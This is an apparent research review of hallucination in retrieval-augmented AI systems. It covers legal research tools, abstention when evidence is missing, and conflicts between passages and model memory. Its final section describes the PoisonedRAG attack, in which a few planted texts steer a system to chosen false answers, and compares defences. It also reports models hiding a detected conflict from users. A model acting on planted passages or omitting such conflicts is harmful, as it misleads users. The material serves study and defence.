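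The researchers scored the answers by hand. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement, and a refusal if it did not address the question. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. A correct answer was grounded if it cited legal sources that supported its key statements and applied to the question, ungrounded if it cited nothing for those statements, and misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support them or did not apply. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. Another scorer, who had not seen the original scores, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4 percent of them.

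This standard is stricter than faithfulness to the retrieved passages. If the search returns an overruled decision and the model summarises it accurately, the answer still counts as a hallucination because the law it describes no longer applies.

The table gives the results as percentages of all queries. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
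|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 45 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the queries, more than any of the products. But the two Thomson Reuters products answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues found that the answers these products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a high rate of useful answers.

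The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's product appears to run on GPT-4, but LexisNexis had published few details of its system. Magesh and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

Part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI comes from answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. If errors were equally likely at every word, answers as long as Westlaw's would raise Lexis+ AI's rate from 21 to about 31 percent, still well below Westlaw's 44 percent.

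### Unsupported citations

Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is false, and the user could find the error by checking almost any recent source on the subject. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning, is true but misgrounded, because the case doesn't support it. This error is harder to catch because the answer agrees with other reliable sources, the case exists and the link works. The user has to read *Miranda* to see that it isn't about marriage.

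With a less famous case, the user may have to read several pages to find out whether it supports the statement. An invented case is easier to catch, because a search for its name finds nothing. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider a real but misleading citation potentially more dangerous than a fabricated one.

By contrast, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer carries little risk, because lawyers will notice it when they read the cited case. Dahn, who was head of product management for Westlaw, worried more about entirely wrong answers, since reading the cited sources does not always reveal the error.

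The disagreement is mostly about whether users read the sources, and court records suggest that many do not. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, in which 933 of 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools and excludes filings without errors, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for any product. But it shows that unsupported citations often get past the person who signs the document.

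### Tracing errors to a stage

One answer from Westlaw's product about the online game *Second Life* included the claim that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created. The cited passage contains nearly those words, but they describe an announcement by Linden, the defendant and the company that ran the game. The search had found the right passage, but the model attributed Linden's statement to the court, which had taken no position.

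Lexis+ AI made a different error on a question about abortion law. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer cited another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which discusses *Casey* and had not been overturned. LexisNexis's system for tracking later decisions showed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds*. To catch the error, a user would have had to look up the later history of *Casey* as well as that of *Reynolds*. Magesh and colleagues ran this query before they built the benchmark, so it does not affect the reported rates.

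Ask Practical Law AI also presented the undue burden test as current, although it had retrieved and cited three articles that discuss the overruling, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model may have misread the articles, or it may have relied on its training data, which would have included many years of text that treated the test as good law. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow a rule common in its training data over the documents it retrieves. If that happened here, the error was a knowledge conflict in which the model followed its training data. Testing this would require running the model again without the articles, which an outside user of the product cannot do.

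A search can also return the wrong document. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with a similar name. When no retrieved passage contains the answer, models often answer anyway.

| Stage | How the failure shows itself | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns the wrong document | The source is real and uses similar words, but concerns another doctrine, court or statute | Check the source's subject and jurisdiction, then search again in different words |
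| The model misreads the right document | The answer reverses the ruling, or presents a party's argument as the court's | Read the cited passage in context and identify who is speaking |
| The answer treats superseded law as current | The answer matches the source, but a later decision or statute changed the rule | Look up the later history of the case that set the rule, not only of the case cited |
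| The citation does not match the statement, or is missing | A true statement cites an unrelated source, or a statement has no source | Compare each statement with its source, and find a source for any statement without one |

Reasoning errors, including misreadings, contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers but only 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's. Failed searches were the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47 percent of its hallucinated answers, compared with 20 percent of Westlaw's. An answer could have several causes. Magesh and colleagues inferred the causes by comparing each answer with the list of retrieved documents, and could not see which excerpts had reached the model. On these figures, better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, and many of Westlaw's errors would have remained.

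Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's product give a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the text is complete and omits cases that Westlaw's database flags as no longer good law. If so, this safety measure leaves the outdated rule in the answer but removes the citation that would have warned the reader.

### The vendors' objections

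The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who was responsible for Practical Law, objected that her company had not built Ask Practical Law AI for research into statutes and court decisions, and had designed it to decline questions outside its guides. This is a good explanation for why 62 percent of the tool's responses were incomplete, but a weaker defence of the answers it did give, nearly half of which were hallucinated.

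Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). Colbert wrote that the company provided access after seeing the paper shortly before its release. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024) added that Thomson Reuters had not released the product to any academic institution, so the refusal did not single out Stanford. Magesh and colleagues then tested the Westlaw product and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

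Jeff Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis, told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. He also told LawSites that the study used a wider definition of hallucination than the company did. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover the upgraded version.

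However, they defend the definition because a tool that linked to the same famous case in every answer would count as free of hallucinations under LexisNexis's narrower standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it gave a useless answer that linked to a real case decided by another judge.

After the Westlaw results appeared, Thomson Reuters replied that the study included kinds of question its customers rarely or never asked. It said the product was about 90 percent accurate on questions typical of real use, but its reply did not include the questions or the graded answers. Magesh and colleagues respond that they were testing the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating the error rate on typical queries, since only the vendors know what users ask. A deliberately hard set of realistic questions is reasonable for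 that test. The study's error rates are therefore good evidence against the advertising, but a poor estimate of how often everyday answers are wrong.

### Error rates since 2024

Studies from 2026 do not show a consistent fall in error rates, although those described here do not repeat the 2024 test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of legal AI, notes that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that existing studies measure different tasks. The products still make errors. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, though a single brief cannot establish an error rate.

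*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between older and newer models. The study tested eight research systems, each pairing one of two retrievers with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if it included at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers for the two OpenAI models.

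| Retriever | Law | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | GDPR | 30.9 | 20.1 |
| BM25 (keywords) | Civil code | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| E5 (embeddings) | GDPR | 20.1 | 36.2 |
| E5 (embeddings) | Civil code | 9.5 | 22.0 |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 lowered the hallucination rate with keyword search but raised it with embedding search. On the GDPR questions with embedding search, GPT-5 made more claims per answer than GPT-4 (9.5 compared with 6.9), but the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted also rose, from 3.0 to 5.6 percent, so longer answers do not fully explain the increase. Most of GPT-5's claims in that share were unsupported rather than contradicted, and some may have been true statements from the model's memory. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, up to 48.3 percent of answers were hallucinated.

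The French figures need caution. For four of the eight systems, including GPT-5, Das and colleagues report more answers with a contradicted claim than answers with any hallucinated claim, which is impossible if both counts use the same judgments. GPT-5's rate is 8.3 percent for any hallucinated claim but 16.6 percent for contradicted claims alone.

Das and colleagues also had legal experts write 142 new questions, and the results showed similar overall trends. Questions with false premises led to many hallucinations in this set, whereas Magesh and colleagues had found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's product usually handled such questions well.

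General assistants that search the web also make many errors on hard questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that each began with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or coding. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge retrieved the full texts to check whether they supported the claims. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30 percent. This is close to Westlaw's 33 percent in 2024, but *HalluHard* used deliberately difficult questions, covered three fields besides law and tested conversations rather than single queries.

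Reviews disagree about whether newer underlying models hallucinate less. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes fairly consistent improvement with each generation. Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

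## Passages that do not contain the answer

A search often returns passages on the right subject that lack the fact the user asked for. Unless the model knows that fact from training, it should say it cannot answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose passages held enough information from questions whose passages did not. This made it possible to distinguish a model that misuses good evidence from one that answers when the evidence is missing.

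### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues define retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is closely related to the question but insufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

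The passages must also supply the links between facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to determine where Bob was born, unless the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence about Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille would make it clear that he lives in France.

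The definition of sufficient context does not mention the correct answer, so a false passage can meet it. For example, "The capital of France is Lyon" is sufficient context for a question about the French capital. Because the test requires only the question and the passages, a working system can apply it before replying to a user.

Joren and colleagues took 115 pairs of questions and passages and labelled by hand whether each passage was sufficient to answer its question. In many pairs, an insufficient passage named the person or thing in the question. They then compared automatic raters with these labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0 percent of the labels when the prompt included a worked example and 87.0 percent when it did not. FLAMe, a smaller model built for grading text, matched 87.8 percent. Checking whether the correct answer appeared word for word in the passage matched 80.9 percent,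 but this method requires already having the answer. Because there were so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the best rater is wide, from about 87 to 96 percent.

In tests on standard question sets, the rater classified the passages as sufficient to answer 77.4 percent of the questions in FreshQA, which come with hand-picked web pages. The figure was about 44 percent for HotpotQA and 45 percent for Musique, where many questions require combining several facts.

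### Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The table shows how five models answered the hand-labelled questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The figures are percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
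| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Every model abstained at least half the time when the passages were insufficient, but most still gave many wrong answers. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when the passages were sufficient, it was among the least reliable when they were not. Each question with insufficient passages is worth almost two points, so small differences between models on these questions mean little.

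Models abstained less readily on the larger sets. Joren and colleagues report that when the passages were insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when a question needed several facts. Depending on the model and the set, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 67 and 89 percent of questions correctly with sufficient passages, and still answered between 33 and 61 percent correctly with insufficient ones.

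Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some came entirely from the model's memory. In other cases, the passage supplied part of the answer. For example, one question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses, but the model has to supply the role from memory. A rule that blocked every answer when the passages were insufficient would block these correct answers too.

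### When passages make a model worse

Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study, report that Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1 percent when given insufficient ones. They do not say which question set these figures come from. The comparison is also uneven, because the study's charts show results without passages for every question in a set, but results with insufficient passages only for the questions where retrieval did not find enough information. Those questions may be harder.

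Harder questions cannot explain the whole rise, however. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without passages fell on the questions that later received insufficient ones, its error rate on that group would have been about 18 percent on HotpotQA or Musique, where the group contains more than half the questions. On FreshQA, where the group is smaller, the rate would have been about 45 percent. Both figures are well below 66.1 percent, so the insufficient passages made Gemma answer wrongly more often.

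The effect varied among small models. Retrieval lowered Mistral 7B's share of wrong answers on HotpotQA from 60.4 to 44.2 percent, counting questions with sufficient and insufficient passages together. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of wrong answers on Musique from 20.8 to 26.8 percent and barely changed it on HotpotQA.

### Abstention in newer models

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The search index held the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. It contained the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later. One of the 300 was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor but not copper.

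Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as an abstention, because a model with an old index has no information about later additions to the game. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without passages, invented a figure of eight points, when the correct figure is four.

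The table gives the percentage of the 300 unanswerable questions on which some of the models correctly abstained. In the third column, the model could request up to two more rounds of searching. The last column shows how often the model attempted the answerable questions after a single search, since a model could score perfectly in the other columns by never answering.

| Model | No passages | One search | Up to three searches | Answerable questions attempted |
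|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 97.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 9.3 | 56.3 | 24.7 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (thinking) | 0.5 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 99.9 |

Thakur and colleagues ran some models both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 40 configurations. The average rate of correct abstention was 17.1 percent without passages, 56.4 percent after one search and 46.4 percent when the model could search again. One search made models much more likely to abstain correctly, the reverse of the 2024 Gemma result. The rate for Gemma 4 31B, from the same family, rose from 6.0 to 83.3 percent.

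The models in the two studies behaved differently without passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question, so retrieval could only lower its abstention rate. Most models in the *Minecraft* test rarely admitted ignorance, and denied the premise in 32.4 percent of their responses. Retrieval cut these denials to 13.8 percent. The *Minecraft* finding holds even when denials count as abstentions, so the strict scoring does not explain it. The passages may have helped by showing what was missing. A list of four kinds of horse armor shows that the fifth is absent, while a passage about mistyped web addresses gives no such clue about a laboratory.

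*DeclineCraft* gives a better-controlled comparison because it uses the same questions in every condition, but it covers only one game. It also includes no Claude models, and its closed models are smaller ones such as GPT-5 mini. Among the models tested, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

Training a model to abstain more can also make it decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to decline when the evidence is missing, raised correct abstentions after one search from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models, especially smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, declined questions they could have answered from their passages.

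### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Joren and colleagues first tried training models to abstain. They took 2,000 questions, changed the expected answer to "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the result. Both models then abstained less often than before this training. On Musique, Mistral's abstentions fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent and its wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent. The other 1,600 questions all had definite answers, and training on them had apparently taught the models to answer rather than abstain.

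Their better remedy leaves the model alone and decides afterwards whether to release its answer. It uses two signals. One is the sufficiency label s, which is 1 or 0 and comes from FLAMe. The other is the model's own confidence c. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model repeatedly whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each and kept the higher. A logistic regression then turns the signals into a probability that the answer is wrong:

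p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − w₁c − w₂s)))

The constants b, w₁ and w₂ come from questions with known answers. The system withholds any answer whose probability of being wrong exceeds a threshold.

With invented constants b = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5, an answer with confidence 0.8 has a 13 percent chance of being wrong if the passages suffice and a 40 percent chance if they do not. With a threshold of 35 percent, the system releases the answer in the first case and withholds it in the second. If the model's confidence rises to 0.95, the chance of error with insufficient passages falls to 30 percent, so the system releases the answer. The method therefore keeps some of the correct answers that a model can give from memory or from partial evidence.

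Lowering the threshold makes the released answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. Joren and colleagues compared the method with one that used confidence alone, with both answering the same share of questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, when the system answered about 70 percent of the questions, the sufficiency label raised accuracy on those answers by more than five percentage points. For Gemma 2 27B on the same set, the gain exceeded ten points when the system answered only the questions it rated safest. On Musique, the label's weight in the regression was zero for Gemma, so the two methods were identical. The label helps when a model already answers a fair share of questions correctly, but it cannot make up for a model that answers few correctly.

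A system can also respond to insufficient passages by searching again. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant built from agents, argues that a sufficiency classifier has no natural place in such a system because searching and answering alternate. Its designers instead require the agent that reads the documents to quote a supporting sentence or abstain. Google's system, however, does check sufficiency between searches. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe an agent that compares the passages and a draft answer with the request, lists what is missing and sends the system back to look for it. The system answered 90.1 percent of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. This score comes from a product announcement and does not measure how often the system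 abstains when no document contains the answer.

The *Minecraft* results suggest that this risk is real. Extra searches significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent.

### Why related text prompts an answer

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. The *Minecraft* test suggests, more specifically, that near matches give the model material for a substitute answer. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the index. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered the average abstention rate.

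Each *Minecraft* question began with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game, so the search often returned passages about the scenario instead of the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested abstained more often. Removing the scenarios also shortened the question the models read, so the change in passages may not explain the whole effect.

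*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) separates these influences better by giving small models the same question with five passages that support the answer, five highly ranked passages that lack it, a mixture, or no passages. As the title indicates, instructing the models to abstain was not enough when the passages were misleading.

Two studies of models' internal features suggest a possible mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, raised or lowered one another's activity. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name, so it apologised and declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features drove this response. They were activated by features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant,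 which suggests that declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect.

For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". The name activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features directly:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raise the "known" features | The model names an apparently random sport, in one case chess |
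| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Raise the unfamiliar-name features | The model still does not decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress the "known" features | The model eventually declines instead of naming a paper |

The Karpathy case shows how the mechanism can produce a false answer. Without intervention, the model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. The model could not recall a paper of his, but his name weakly activated the "known" features, which suppressed the refusal.

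The first two interventions and the last support the account, but the third went against expectations. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push features far beyond their normal values to get clear effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar SAE features in the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE feature, they calculated the difference between the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities that activated it, then looked for features that separated the two groups well in all four categories. The features that did this best were in the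 middle layers. One feature in Gemma 2 2B activates on "20 Angry Men" but not on the real film *12 Angry Men*.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The interventions were strong, with steering vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

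Ferrando and colleagues found one way such features might act. Some later attention heads carry recalled facts to the end of the prompt. Raising the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the entity's name, even when the entity was famous, and raising the known-entity feature made them attend more.

Both studies tested recall without retrieved passages, so applying their findings to RAG is an inference. A passage full of details about a person might activate the "known" features, as Karpathy's name did, and suppress a refusal even though the requested detail is missing. To test this, researchers could ask the same unanswerable questions with and without related passages, measure how active these features are, and suppress them while the passages remain in the prompt. This explanation would also have to account for why one search made most models in the *Minecraft* test more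 willing to decline. Other researchers have found SAE features that switch refusals on and off when passages are present, but these may not be the features that respond to a familiar name.

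## False and planted passages

A passage that states a false answer counts as sufficient context, so it passes a sufficiency check. Unless another passage contradicts it, the model can check the answer only against its memory. In tests, models have often replaced a correct answer from memory with a false one from the passage.

### Graded falsehoods

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how far a passage could depart from the truth before models stopped repeating it. They used 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page that contained the answer. The researchers then created up to ten false versions of each passage. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names in three ways, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn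 Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". Each model answered every question without a passage, then with the true and false versions.

The models are now outdated, but the design is still useful because it includes both questions on which only the model's memory was correct and questions on which only the passage was. If every passage in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score for accuracy by ignoring them all. The table shows the two groups separately. The figures are percentages of each group, and the remaining answers matched neither source.

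| Model | Only memory correct: followed passage | Only memory correct: kept memory | Only passage correct: followed passage | Only passage correct: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |

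Claude Opus followed false passages about half as often as GPT-4o but followed true ones equally often. It was therefore better at distinguishing false passages from true ones, rather than generally more likely to rely on memory.

Wu and colleagues found that all the models they examined followed a passage less often the further it departed from the truth. In one question, they asked the models for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It kept that answer when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but adopted the passage's figure when it was the correct 30 mg or 45 mg, which is 50 percent too high.

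Confidence had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer without a passage, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the passage 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the model and subject. Even at the steepest of these slopes, a model with complete confidence would follow the passage only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

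Wu and colleagues used this pattern to choose between answers. They ran the model with and without the passage, ranked each answer's confidence against other answers produced the same way, and kept the one with the higher rank. On questions where at least one source was correct, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. The model gave up correct answers about a third as often as before, but it kept wrong answers from memory four times as often.

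GPT-4 also followed passages less when prompted to use reasonable judgement than when prompted to rely strictly on the text.

### Models in 2026

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept only multiple-choice questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a passage. For exam questions in psychology, economics and health, they had a language model choose the most believable wrong option and write a short article supporting it, with references. They also used passages from two existing test sets.

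Most answers followed the false passage on every set except FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of responses included a warning to the user that the passage conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The psychology articles misled the models most and led to the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

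These results do not show whether models have improved since *ClashEval*, because the newer falsehoods were chosen to be believable and many of the older ones were absurd. The prompt also did not specify whether to answer from the article or from general knowledge, so some models may have answered as if the question tested reading comprehension.

That excuse is weaker in a second experiment, which gave the models documents to use in realistic tasks. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest. The user asked the model either to add it to personal study notes or to update an emergency department's protocol with it. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the riskier requests, while GPT-5.4 more often did the work and corrected the error. The other three models were about as willing to do the high-stakes task as the low-stakes one.

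The pattern from 2024 persisted. The five models rated each document's plausibility from 0 to 3. As the rating rose, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25 percent, so users got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to catch alone.

### Planted texts

In these tests, researchers put the false passages directly in the prompt. In a working system, an attacker has to get a text into the collection and have the search return it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few planted texts could decide the answer to a chosen question, even in a collection of millions of texts.

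"PoisonedRAG" describes an attack that plants false texts in the collection a system searches. For each of 100 questions per test set, the researchers chose a false answer and added five texts supporting it. The three collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine texts. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker could not read the collection, query the language model or examine the retriever. Across eight models, the system gave the chosen false answer to between 88 and 99 percent of the questions. With GPT-4, the rate was 97 percent on Natural Questions, 93 percent on HotpotQA and 92 percent on MS MARCO, a set built from web searches.

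Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a larger collection, 21 million passages from the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues had used, and it succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time. In the main test on Natural Questions, 96 percent of the passages the search returned were planted, so the model had almost no genuine text to compare them with. The attack was less effective against an agent that ran its own searches, but it still succeeded on 52 to 72 percent of questions.

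The planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would probably miss the attack.

Zou and colleagues also tried four simple defences. Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97 to 87 percent. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, and a filter for unnatural text could not catch most planted passages without discarding many genuine ones. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped most, because at least 45 of them were genuine, but the attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41 percent of the time.

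### Defences since 2024

In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their defence with four earlier ones, using GPT-4o and five planted texts per question. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's choice, then the percentage that were correct.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 2 | 95 / 5 | 88 / 12 |
| InstructRAG | 98 / 2 | 83 / 17 | 81 / 19 |
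| RobustRAG | 91 / 8 | 73 / 26 | 71 / 27 |
| Astute RAG | 52 / 44 | 31 / 65 | 34 / 65 |
| TrustRAG | 7 / 75 | 0 / 91 | 2 / 93 |
| ShieldRAG | 2 / 82 | 2 / 93 | 0 / 97 |
| No passages at all | – / 82 | – / 90 | – / 94 |

InstructRAG has the model explain which passages are useful. RobustRAG processes each passage separately and combines the results, which cannot help much when most of the passages are planted. The three stronger defences all have the model generate information from memory and weigh it against the passages. TrustRAG first removes groups of suspiciously similar passages. ShieldRAG gets a candidate answer from each passage and searches again for evidence about each candidate.

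The last row shows that GPT-4o could answer 82 to 94 percent of the questions from memory, with no passages, so a defence that discarded every document would have scored the same. ShieldRAG beat that score by at most three points. This is little evidence of how well ShieldRAG would work on, for example, a company's private records, where the model has no stored answer.

Other work gives reasons to discount published success rates. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used planted texts with a telltale feature that a filter could detect. In their own re-implementation, removing the feature from PoisonedRAG's texts raised the share that one published filter missed from 19 to 76 percent. Twelve of the evaluations did not report how many genuine documents the defence would block at the setting it used.

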